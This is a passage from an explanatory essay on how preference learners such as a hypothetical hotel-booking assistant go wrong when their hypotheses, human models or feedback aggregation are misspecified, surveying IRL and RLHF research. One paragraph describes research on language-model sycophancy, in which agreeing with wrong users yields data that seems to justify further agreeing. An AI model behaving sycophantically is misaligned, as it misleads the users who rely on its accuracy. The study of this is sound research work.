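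*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a more extreme result for a small artificial environment. The reward function that best fits the comparisons there is the long-run value of each state, which includes the value of whatever the state leads to. An agent that treats this value as the reward stays in a promising state and never collects the true reward that the state could lead to. It earns −1 per step on average, while the best policy would earn a positive amount. The example is built to make the gap large, so it doesn't show how often a well-fitting reward function goes this wrong.

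### When the posterior misses the best hypothesis

For some models, the hypothesis that predicts best also gives the best advice. In the standard linear model, the hypothesis with the least KL divergence also has the smallest average squared error, so an analyst who cares only about squared error might accept a false model if the posterior settled on that hypothesis. But Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that the posterior can move away from it as data accumulates.

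In their simplest experiment, they toss a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they draw x at random between −1 and 1 and make y pure noise around zero. On tails, they set both x and y to exactly zero. The hypotheses are polynomial curves of degree up to 50, all with the same amount of noise at every x. The best hypothesis is a flat line at zero, which is also the simplest, and the prior gives substantial weight to the simplest class.

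With 100 data points, the posterior's average curve already overfits badly. In the main experiments, which use many independent features instead of powers of x, the posterior shifts to more complex hypotheses as the sample grows. The points at exactly zero cause these problems, even though they lie on the line the analyst hopes to find. Without them, ordinary Bayesian inference does very well.

A weighted blend of many complex curves can predict a narrow spread at x = 0 and a wider one elsewhere, which no single hypothesis in the space can do. The blend therefore has a higher log-likelihood than the flat line, and the posterior keeps its weight on the complex curves, even though the blend has a much larger squared error than the flat line.

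Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem does not rule this out, because its conditions fail for this regression model. Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrate the problem in simulations, and say that whether it occurs in real data needs further study. With a single model of high but fixed complexity, the posterior eventually recovered, but only after far more data than a correct model would have needed. A designer who includes a good approximation to Alice's preferences therefore cannot be sure that Rob will find it.

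### When Rob's bookings produce his evidence

In the examples so far, Rob's beliefs have had no effect on the kind of data he receives. A working assistant mostly sees how Alice reacts to the hotels it books. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that an agent's own behaviour then determines which false hypothesis fits best. Let σ(a) be the share of the time it has taken action a, and D_a(r) the divergence of hypothesis r from the truth on the data that a produces. The agent's beliefs gather on hypotheses that come close to minimising:

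K(r, σ) = the sum over a of σ(a) · D_a(r)

If the shares settle, they settle at an equilibrium, where the agent's actions are reasonable given its beliefs and its beliefs best fit the data those actions produce. Esponda and colleagues also give examples in which the shares never settle.

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what can happen to an agent with two hypotheses and two actions. Their agent uses Thompson sampling, which means that it draws a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts as if that hypothesis were true. Suppose Rob does this each time he books, and then finds out whether Alice was satisfied. Consider two possible Alices, neither of whom matches either of his hypotheses:

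| | Satisfied at the Station | Satisfied at the Garden |
|---|---|---|
| Price hypothesis | 70% | 30% |
| Quiet hypothesis | 30% | 70% |
| An easily pleased Alice | 60% | 80% |
| A demanding Alice | 30% | 40% |

With the easily pleased Alice, the results at each hotel support the hypothesis that recommends it. Her 60% satisfaction rate at the Station fits the price hypothesis better, and her 80% rate at the Garden fits the quiet hypothesis better. Dai and colleagues call this the self-confirming regime. Rob eventually books the same hotel on every trip, and which one depends on early luck. If he starts with his original 70% prior for price, he ends up at the Station about 34% of the time. He is then certain that she wants a low price, and on every trip she is 20 percentage points less likely to be satisfied than she would be at the Garden.

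With the demanding Alice, Rob is in the self-defeating regime. When he books the Station, she is satisfied 30% of the time, as the quiet hypothesis predicts, so he shifts towards the Garden. There she is satisfied 40% of the time, which fits the price hypothesis better, so he shifts back towards the Station. His beliefs never settle, and in the long run he books the Station on a third of all trips. He keeps getting informative evidence, as the fourth condition on the checklist requires, but he cannot learn Alice's true preferences because they are not among his hypotheses.

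If one hypothesis fits better at both hotels, Rob converges on it whatever he does. Dai and colleagues also argue that the more hypotheses an agent has, the harder it is to keep moving among all of them forever, so the agent should more often end up with one or a few.

A firm learning about demand may have two hypotheses that are wrong in the same way about how strongly customers react to price. The outcome depends on whether they underestimate or overestimate the reaction. If they underestimate it, a high price can sell less than either hypothesis predicts, which supports the one under which a low price is best. The low price can then sell more than predicted, which supports the one under which a high price is best. The firm may keep changing its price forever, although demand never changes. If both hypotheses overestimate the reaction, this cycle can't occur, but the firm may get stuck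 on the wrong price.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the same theory to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. The agent in their model cannot tell approval from accuracy, so agreeing can produce data that seems to justify more agreeing. Depending on the rewards, the agent either stays sycophantic or repeatedly moves in and out of sycophancy. The researchers found the patterns the theory predicts in experiments with language models from six families. This is some evidence that the theory describes real systems, but a reward model that gave high scores to agreement would also produce sycophancy without this feedback loop.

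### Missing and surplus features

Designers who doubt that a hypothesis space contains the true preferences can make it larger. Milli and colleagues used simulations to compare the effects of leaving out features that matter to a person and adding features that don't. In each round, a simulated person orders one of 10 actions, and the robot either obeys or does what it estimates would be best for her. Each action has 10 features, and its value to her is a weighted sum of them. The simulation draws both the features and her weights from standard normal distributions.

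She is noisily rational, with a noise level of 2 (0 would mean perfectly rational), so she is about 2.7 times as likely to order one action as another worth 2 points less. The robot looks for the feature weights that make her past orders most likely. Milli and colleagues vary how many features the robot represents and measure how much more reward it earns than a robot that always obeys.

A robot with surplus features still did better than one that always obeyed, and its advantage still approached the maximum possible. A robot with missing features sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed, and it disobeyed more often than it would have with the right features. The effects differ because a robot with surplus features can still represent the true preferences by giving the irrelevant features a weight of zero, whereas no choice of weights can make up for a missing feature.

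The simulation probably understates the harm from missing features, because it draws every feature independently, so a missing feature is uncorrelated with the ones the robot has. In Alice's case, being near her sister was correlated with quiet, so Rob also learned a false weight for quiet.

The same independence makes extra features look safer than they are. Adding every conceivable feature could bring the true preferences into the hypotheses, but along with many others that fit the evidence equally well, as preferences for quiet and for luxury did when the two always occurred together. Milli and colleagues' advice to err on the side of more features is sound when the designer can also vary the options enough to tell the features apart.

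### Whether there is a true reward function to find

Adding features assumes that some reward function describes what Alice wants. Several philosophers and AI researchers deny this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people's values sometimes give them no way to rank two options. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option and still not think the two are equally good.

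A reward function has to rank any two options or score them equally. The paper cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, and concludes that utility functions are at best approximations. It also argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values when they face a choice. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticises the assumption that each person has a complete ordering of outcomes that is the same in every context. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), current methods for fine-tuning language models treat preferences as unchanging.

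If this is right, no prior over reward functions can include the truth, and Berk's result describes what Rob will come to believe. Suppose Alice cannot rank a cheap hotel against a quiet one, and picks each half the time when Rob makes her choose. If some of Rob's hypotheses imply that she picks the quiet one 30% of the time and the rest imply 70%, he will probably become certain that she has a preference, and chance will decide which hotel he thinks she prefers.

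Adding a hypothesis that Alice is indifferent would stop Rob from wandering, but that hypothesis would still be wrong. If Alice were indifferent, a small discount on the cheap hotel should make her prefer it. If she can't compare the two, the discount may make no difference.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws on Berlin to argue that assistance games make a false moral assumption when they treat human values as a utility function with unknown parameters. That conclusion depends on Berlin's pluralism, which is influential but contested. The evidence that some preferences are incomplete also doesn't show that most everyday preferences are.

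One reply is to enlarge the hypothesis space again to include structures that leave some options unranked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests rewards with several separate components, or intervals instead of single numbers. If the Station is worth between 1 and 3 to Alice and the Garden between 2 and 4, the intervals overlap and Rob leaves the two unranked. He still ranks a third hotel, worth between 5 and 6, above both. Rob then has a true hypothesis to learn, and the other conditions on the checklist apply as before.

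Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the problem, since Rob must still book something. He can weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask Alice every time, but asking every time would be impractical for a system that makes millions of decisions. The objection is weak for hotels, because if Alice has no preference between two rooms, either will do, and she can decide herself when she cares to. It is much stronger when a system must trade liberty against security for many people, because an arbitrary choice could do serious harm and be hard to reverse.

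Another reply is to keep the utility function but let it depend on context and on whole sequences of events. It can then represent the wish to keep a promise, which is hard to express with a reward that depends only on the present situation. But such functions can fit any behavior. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more, but a function that assigns a value of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases explains them just as well and doesn't help predict what she will buy next.

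*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that a reward function can be a useful approximation, even if it is never exactly true, for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Booking a hotel is usually such a task. But Rob's learning rule selects the approximation that best predicts Alice's choices. Designers would still have to check that Rob gives her good advice when he uses it, especially in situations unlike those in which he learned it.

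## Checking the model of how people give feedback

Rob can become certain of something false even if his hypotheses include the true preferences and his evidence distinguishes them from every other hypothesis. This happens when his model of how people give feedback is wrong, which breaks the third condition on the checklist.

Suppose Alice pays for her room when she books it and learns the next day how well she slept. The Station saves her money worth 2 points. The Garden gives her a good night's rest, which Rob thinks is worth either 3 points or 1 point to her. It is actually worth 3, so the Garden is the better hotel for her. But Alice is short-sighted. When she books, she counts anything that will happen tomorrow at a third of its value, so the Garden seems worth only 1 point to her. Apart from that, she is noisily rational, with β = 1. Rob's designers didn't know she was short-sighted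 and assumed she was just noisily rational.

| What rest is worth | Chance she books the Garden, by Rob's model | Chance she books the Garden, by a correct model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points (the truth) | 73% | 27% |
| 1 point | 27% | 16% |

Alice books the Garden 27% of the time, the rate Rob's model predicts for someone who hardly cares about rest. Each booking lowers the log odds of the true hypothesis by 0.46 nats on average, so ten typical bookings cut its odds by a factor of about 100, and twenty by a factor of about 10,000. If Rob had started out 70% sure of the truth and ignored all the evidence, he would have booked the Garden. After studying her behaviour, he books the Station on every trip, and she loses a point each time. He has no reason to suspect a problem, because the false hypothesis fits her bookings perfectly.

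With the correct model, he would have learned the truth from the same bookings, but slowly. Each booking would have provided about 0.04 nats of evidence, so he would have needed about 120 of them to shift the odds by a factor of 100.

### The wrong noise level

Some errors in the human model do much less damage. One is a wrong noise level, written β here as in the off-switch papers, with 0 for a perfectly rational person. In the simulations of Milli and colleagues, the weights θ that a person gives to an action's features affect her choices only through the ratio θ/β. Suppose her true noise level is β₀ and the robot assumes β′. Its maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes her past orders most probable, is then:

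estimate under β′ = (β′/β₀) × estimate under β₀

If Rob assumes twice the true noise level, he doubles every weight to compensate. This leaves the ranking of the hotels unchanged, so he makes the same bookings as with the right noise level. Milli and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why maximum-entropy IRL, a popular method that amounts to fixing the noise level at 1, works well in practice.

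They also prove that a robot that makes the best use of its prior lacks this protection. The more noise it assumes, the more its prior counts relative to the evidence. Under Rob's original hypotheses, with a prior of 30% for quiet and 70% for price, he should book the Garden if his probability for quiet is above one third. After one tap on the Garden, that probability rises to 58% if he assumes a noise level of 1, but only to 32% if he assumes 20, so he books the Station. If his prior allows for preferences of every strength, the difference disappears as taps accumulate, because the posterior settles on the same rescaled weights.

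If the learner assumes the wrong noise level, maximum likelihood still identifies the preferred option only if the learner can rescale the values. Rob can't, because his two original hypotheses have fixed values. Suppose Alice wants quiet and has a noise level of 10, so she taps the Garden 55% of the time. If Rob assumes a noise level of 1, the quiet hypothesis predicts 88% and the price hypothesis predicts 27%. Both fit badly, but the price hypothesis is closer in KL divergence, so Rob settles on it whether he uses maximum likelihood or Bayes' rule. If he could consider any difference in value between the hotels, he would conclude that she slightly prefers the Garden and book it. Designers who are unsure of the noise level should therefore include weak and strong versions of each preference.

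A wrong scale can still mislead Rob when he weighs Alice's preferences against something he measures separately, such as how much a question annoys her. If his estimates of her weights are all double the true values, he will think a better hotel is worth twice as much annoyance as it really is.

### The wrong set of options

A person's choice is evidence of their preferences only relative to the other options they had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

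Suppose Rob wants to know whether Alice likes quiet hotels or lively ones. The Garden is the quietest, the Station is in the middle and a hostel above a bar is the liveliest. Each step along this scale is worth 2 points to her, in one direction or the other, and β is 1. The Garden was full when Alice booked, so she chose the Station over the hostel. What Rob should conclude depends on which hotels he thinks were available to her:

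| Options Rob thinks she had | What her booking tells him |
|---|---|
| Station and hostel (the truth) | Odds of 7.4 to 1 in favour of quiet |
| Station, hostel and Garden | Nothing |
| Station and Garden | Odds of 7.4 to 1 in favour of lively |

If Rob wrongly adds the Garden to the list, her booking looks like a compromise and he learns nothing from it. If he also forgets the hostel, he thinks she picked the liveliest hotel available and concludes the opposite of the truth.

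Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the robot's list of options compares with the person's, and by whether the person's list contains the best option on either list. They ran simulations in four small grid worlds, where a person demonstrates a route to a goal that may cross lava, and the robot infers her reward function from that route. They measured regret, the amount of reward the robot lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one. Negative regret means the error helped.

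| Class | The robot's list | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options she didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, since most errors were too small to change the robot's route. The average for B3 is high because of a few cases of very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In B3, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, as it was when Rob thought Alice had rejected the Garden for the Station. In B2, the list includes everything the person really rejected, so their choice normally still looks better than some alternative.

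Classes A1 and A2 mirror each other. If the person would choose the same option from either list, swapping the lists turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that average regret is therefore zero if each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. Real errors may not balance out. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to treat a goal as the end of a task. The robot assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided all the lava but never reached the goal. This extra option produced a regret of 0.67.

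The researchers suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since this makes the B3 error less likely. This is sensible if a shorter list would leave out things the person considered, but a long list also includes more options that she never noticed, like the cheaper peanuts. An assistant can avoid some of the guesswork by recording which hotels the booking site displayed.

### When irrational behaviour is informative

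Errors about the options can happen even with a perfectly rational person. Systematic biases such as Alice's short-sightedness are harder to fix, because people have many of them and psychologists have precise models of only some. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared the effects of different biases by changing the standard equation for planning ahead, one part at a time. A smaller discount factor made a simulated person short-sighted, and exaggerating the chance of good outcomes made her optimistic. Other changes made her overestimate her control over random events, weigh losses more than gains, or judge an experience by its best moment.

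The experiments used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. In 20 small random environments, a robot watched each simulated person and updated its beliefs over 64 possible reward functions. When the robot used the right model of the person's bias, it often learned more than it could have from a perfectly rational person. With 30 observed steps, this happened at some strength of every type of bias except the one about losses and gains.

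A rational person may do the same thing whatever she wants, so watching her may reveal little about her preferences. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and the drivers differed in how much they valued speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, so the robot learned almost nothing about their preferences (0.004 nats of information). Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed swerved off the road to overtake, while the others merged. The robot gained 0.70 nats from watching them, about half of the 1.39 nats it needed to identify the true reward function out of four.

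Alice's short-sightedness has the opposite effect in the hotel example. Each booking by a fully far-sighted Alice would have given the robot 0.46 nats of evidence for the truth, more than ten times as much as a booking by the short-sighted Alice gives a robot that understands her. A bias helps only when it makes people with different preferences behave more differently from each other.

If the robot wrongly assumed noisy rationality, it did much worse, and sometimes worse than if it had kept its prior and learned nothing. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a grid world who can see only a few steps ahead. She walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see the larger one farther away. The robot assumes she considered both, and concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one.

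A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid the worst errors. In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a robot that modeled the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as steep discounting when the person actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead. A rough model could also help Rob. If he assumed that Alice counted tomorrow at half its value instead of a third, he would expect her to book the Garden 38% of the time if rest was worth 3 to her and 18% of the time if it was worth 1. Her actual rate of 27% is slightly closer to 18% in KL divergence, so he would still wrongly conclude that rest was worth 1, but the evidence against the truth would be only about 0.004 nats per booking instead of 0.46.

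Each simulated person had a single bias, but real people have several at once, and Chan and colleagues note that some biases are still undiscovered. They also say that using a bias to learn more, rather than just limiting its harm, requires a precise model.

### How much error is tolerable

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives nearly right preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two results that suggest opposite answers. Both concern maximum-likelihood estimates and measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts.

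The discouraging theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any data and any assumed model of how people choose, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose preferences the learner gets badly wrong. This can happen even when every observed action was the one she was most likely to take. The squared error is more than half the largest value that the space of reward parameters allows, so it has no upper limit if that space is unbounded.

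For example, suppose Rob asks Alice for her nightly budget and she says 140. Rob infers that she is happy to spend money. In fact she hates spending it, but she is drawn to the exact figure of 140, and not to 139.99 or 140.01. This quirk affects such a narrow range that it barely changes the distribution of her answers, but it makes 140 her most likely answer.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks have to coincide with the very actions that the learner happened to observe. Their encouraging theorem rules such quirks out. It assumes that only one set of reward parameters fits the person's behaviour, and that the log-probability of each action curves downwards as the parameters change, with a curvature of at least c, both for the real person and for the model. Then:

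average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence of the real person from the model

The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence. If designers make the human model a hundred times more accurate, as measured by the divergence, the limit on the error itself therefore falls only tenfold.

The bound's usefulness depends on c. For the short-sighted Alice, with rest worth between 1 and 3 points, c is about 0.015 and the divergence is 0.46 nats, so the bound allows a squared error of up to 62. Rob's squared error is 4, the largest possible in that range. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the divergence that short-sightedness can cause, but it is very loose for people who plan far ahead. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit is 200 nats. The theorems show that improving a human model eventually helps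 under these assumptions, but designers will rarely be able to use them to establish that a particular model is good enough.

The experiments are more reassuring than the formulas. In grid worlds and in the game Lunar Lander, the researchers simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how their actions would turn out, or were still learning the task. Small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the assumed model step by step from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation, the inferred reward became more accurate. The only unknown in that game's reward was the position of the landing pad, so the test provides little evidence about preferences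 with many parts.

#### Exact conditions

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which differences between the real person and the model do no harm at all. They assume unlimited data and a learner that can consider every possible reward function, and they obtain conditions that are both necessary and sufficient:

| What Rob assumes about Alice | What he wants to get right | What has to be true of the real Alice |
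|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | The best policies | She is exactly as he assumes |
| Noisily rational | The best policies | In every situation she sometimes takes each action, and she takes the best ones most often |
| Noisily rational | The ranking of all policies | She is noisily rational, at any noise level |

The test in the middle row is lenient. Alice can make more mistakes when she is tired, or confuse her second-best option with her third, and Rob will still learn what is best for her. The short-sighted Alice fails because she usually books the worse hotel. Designers therefore have a fairly simple way to check any bias they suspect: they can ask whether it ever makes a worse option the most common choice. The test in the last row is much stricter, and it matters when Rob can't get the best option and must choose among the others.

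Neither condition helps if Rob is wrong about how Alice discounts the future or about what she expects her actions to lead to. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate show that even a slight mistake about either can make the best policies under the learned reward differ from those under the true reward. In their 2024 paper, they prove that a small mistake can even leave the two reward functions nearly unrelated, though they had expected its effects to be small.

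This seems to contradict the linear bound, which covers short-sighted people, but the two papers make different assumptions about the reward. Hong and colleagues assume that the person's behaviour fits only one set of parameters. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, so they must account for potential shaping, which changes rewards in a way that cancels out over time and leaves behaviour the same. The changes cancel out at only one discount factor. If Alice discounts at 0.90 and Rob assumes 0.91, two reward functions that would make her act identically can look very different to him, and he can't tell which is hers.

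As with changes in the environment, the worst cases arise only with large shaping terms, and designers can exclude many of them by restricting the hypothesis space. In an extreme example from Skalse and Abate, only one kind of step carries any reward, so a wrong discount factor does no harm because it no longer affects which policies are best.

The 2024 paper also covers people whose behaviour differs slightly from the model in any way. A human model is robust to such differences if and only if reward functions that are far apart always lead to clearly different behaviour. No continuous model, including the noisily rational one, meets this condition, because people who hardly care about a choice behave almost alike, whichever option they prefer. If the Garden is worth 0.01 more to Alice than the Station, she books it 50.25% of the time, and a quirk that lowers this to 49.75% would lead Rob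 to conclude that she prefers the Station. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof relies on such weak preferences, which may be rare. Misreading one would also make very little difference to Alice in this example.

### Learning the biases as well

If designers don't know Alice's biases, they could have Rob learn both her biases and her preferences from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann examined this idea in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They use the term "planner" for the rule that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. Rob observes only Alice's behaviour and has to work out both her planner and her reward function from it.

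Suppose Alice books the Station 73% of the time. All of these explanations fit equally well:

| How Alice chooses (planner) | What she wants (reward function) | Better hotel for her |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | The Station is worth 1 more | Station |
| Short-sighted, counting tomorrow at a third | Rest is worth 3, saving money 2 | Garden |
| Perverse, usually picking the worse option | The Garden is worth 1 more | Garden |
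| From habit, whatever she wants | Anything at all | Unknown |

The perverse explanation is available for any behaviour. Let p be any planner and R any reward function. Define a perverse planner p⁻ that does whatever p would do if every reward had the opposite sign:

p⁻(R) = p(−R), and therefore p⁻(−R) = p(R)

A perverse person with reversed preferences acts exactly like the original person in every situation, so Rob's odds between the two never move from his prior. This is the identifiability problem again, in a much worse form. Potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but reversing the reward makes them the worst.

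Rob cannot rely on choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. Turning a description of p and R into one of p⁻ and −R only takes an added instruction to flip the sign in two places, so the perverse explanation is almost as simple as the original. Other explanations may be simpler than the truth. A full account of Alice's biases would be long, while "she is perfectly rational, and what she wants is to do exactly what she does" needs only a description of her behaviour. In Skalse and Abate's summary of the theorem, a learner that prefers the simplest combination of planner and reward will always have degenerate solutions available.

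The theorem rules out learning preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone. It doesn't rule out adding assumptions about what people want or how they choose, and fairly weak ones can help a lot. Suppose Rob assumes that nobody wants to pay more for the same room. If Alice picks the cheaper of two identical rooms 90% of the time, the perverse planner predicts that she will do so only 10% of the time, so each time she picks the cheaper room, the odds shift against that planner by a factor of 9. These choices don't distinguish short-sightedness from noisy rationality, because both predict that she will take the cheaper room.

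Rob can tell those two apart by looking at bookings that Alice pays for at checkout the next day. The short-sighted Alice now discounts the saving as well as the rest, so she values the Station at two thirds of a point and the Garden at 1, and books the Garden 58% of the time. A noisily rational Alice who cares little about rest would still book it 27% of the time. About 21 such bookings would typically shift the odds by a factor of 100.

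Even then, Rob has learned only how Alice weighs today against tomorrow, not whether this weighting is a mistake. Perhaps she really cares less about tomorrow, and would say so if asked. Her bookings are the same in either case, so someone has to decide whether Rob should serve the preferences she acts on or those she would have if she cared about tomorrow as much as today. Alice's own considered view would be useful evidence, but Rob needs a model of human behavior to interpret that too.

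Shah, Gundotra and colleagues made an early attempt to learn biases in *On the feasibility of learning, rather than assuming, human biases for reward inference* (2019). They used demonstrations from many similar tasks and learned the planner and the reward in separate steps. According to Hong and colleagues, they concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Their method improved very little on assuming noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues blamed this on their neural network, which planned less reliably than an exact method. Better networks might therefore reduce some of the difficulty, but they could not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

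### People who are still learning

Most methods for learning preferences assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. But someone using a film recommender may try several genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers, so her early choices are weak evidence of her tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer about such a person when the observer sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it.

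The first of two kinds of learner is a no-regret learner, whose average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero over time. Rob can find out what is best for her by assuming that she most wants whatever she chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, his total loss under this rule is at most 1 more than hers.

Rob can't learn anything else with certainty. Suppose Alice books the Garden on every trip from the start. She would have no regret even if she valued all the hotels equally, so Rob can't rule that out. If the Garden closed, he wouldn't know whether it mattered where he sent her.

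The other kind of learner is noisily rational about her current estimates, which gradually approach the truth. Rob can then recover how much each option is worth to her, apart from a constant, by counting her choices. With β for reliability this time, and p(a) for the share of trips on which she has chosen option a, his estimate is:

value of a = (1/β) × [log p(a) − the average of log p over all options]

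If her total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of trips, his does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so his average error per trip shrinks towards zero. The early trips, when she hardly knew the hotels, matter less and less. The upper bound on his error is larger when she rarely chooses some options, because he then has little data about them.

This result is encouraging for an assistant whose user is inexperienced, but it assumes that Rob knows β and that Alice's estimates converge on the hotels' true value to her. If she never learns to give enough weight to how tired she will be the next day, Rob will converge on her mistaken estimates.

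### Combining several kinds of feedback

Different kinds of feedback may have different flaws, so one kind can make up for errors in the model of another. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations, pairwise comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. Each kind has its own model of how people give it, and a neural network uses all of them to estimate a single distribution over reward functions. These models determine how strongly each piece of feedback counts, so designers don't have to choose a weight for each kind.

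The researchers then made these models wrong on purpose. They made the simulated people's comparisons and demonstrations noisier than the system assumed, added noise to their ratings, and changed how readily they pressed stop. The table gives the results in a grid world with a cliff, where a near-optimal policy scores 100 and a random one scores 0.

| Feedback with the wrong model | Used alone, right model | Used alone, wrong model | Used with the other three, wrong model |
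|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 | 47 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 | 15 | 38 |
| Ratings | 41 | 30 | 100 |
| Stops | 84 | 29 | 100 |

The combined system scored 100 when its models of all four kinds of feedback were right. It still scored well when only its model of comparisons, ratings or stops was wrong, but a wrong model of demonstrations lowered its score to 38, close to the 43 it scored when all four were wrong. These scores are averages over ten runs that varied a good deal, but a second grid world showed the same pattern. A wrong model of demonstrations may do the most damage because a demonstration consists of many steps and the system applies the wrong noise level to each one, so it quickly becomes overconfident.

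All the feedback was simulated, and the errors were mostly about how noisy people's feedback is, which is one of the safer things to get wrong. A bias that affects every kind of feedback would be harder to offset. If Alice also rated hotels at the moment of booking, her ratings would be as short-sighted as her choices, and Rob would only become certain of the wrong answer sooner.

Ratings Alice gives the morning after would be more useful, because by then she knows how she slept. Bayes' rule adds up the evidence from all sources, so the outcome depends on how much each provides. Every booking by the short-sighted Alice moves Rob 0.46 nats away from the truth. If each morning-after rating moves him 0.3 nats towards it, and he gets one rating per booking, he still converges on the false hypothesis, but more slowly. If each rating moves him 0.6 nats instead, he converges on the truth, though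 with two bookings for every rating he would again converge on the false hypothesis.

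## Checking what comparisons from many evaluators teach

In RLHF, the feedback usually comes from many evaluators rather than from Alice alone. Developers pool the comparisons and fit a single reward model, as if one noisily rational person had made every choice. This human model is wrong if the evaluators want different things, see different things or are not equally attentive, so the third condition on the checklist often fails.

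With unlimited data, a flexible enough reward model converges on the scores that best predict the pooled choices, as measured by KL divergence. These scores can be a poor guide to what is good for people. Suppose Rob's developers ask travellers to compare two answers he could give to a question about hotels. Answer A ranks the hotels by price, and answer B ranks them by how quiet they are.

| Travellers | Share | Value of A | Value of B |
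|---|---|---|---|
| Sound sleepers | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Light sleepers | 40% | 0 | 5 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 2 |

If every traveller picks the answer worth more to them, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The fitted model then scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and Rob learns to give A, even though B is worth more than three times as much as A on average.

More comparisons would only make the developers more certain of the 0.41. A cleverer method couldn't find the averages from these choices either. If the light sleepers valued B at 1 instead of 5, they would make the same choices, but A would have the higher average (0.6 against 0.4).

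Mistakes would help here, as they did when Rob was learning from Alice alone. If every traveller is noisily rational with β = 1, sound sleepers pick A only 73% of the time, while light sleepers almost never pick it. A then wins 44% of the comparisons, so the fitted model ranks B first. But if the travellers are less noisy, with β above about 1.6, the model ranks A first again.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

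*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. In the example, the hidden context is whether a traveller sleeps lightly. It can also be the instructions an evaluator followed or a random error of judgement.

They prove that a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average, over the other answers, of the share of evaluators who prefer it:

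BC(a) = the average over b of P(an evaluator prefers a to b)

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any answer any score.

The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two answers, but with more, its result can depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose the developers add answer C, which ranks hotels by quietness but uses old data. Everyone prefers B to C, but light sleepers still prefer C to A.

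| Answer | Share who prefer it to A | Share who prefer it to B | Share who prefer it to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Adding a worse copy of B has moved B into first place. The fitted model now predicts that 58% of travellers would choose B over A, when only 40% would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as A does here. B has the higher average value in this example, but the same switch would occur if light sleepers valued B at only 1. The paper also notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas in RLHF a language model can produce a vast range of outputs and changes as developers collect data.

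Evaluators can also gain by lying. If the sound sleepers falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would rank first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this incentive makes RLHF vulnerable to people who want to influence the model.

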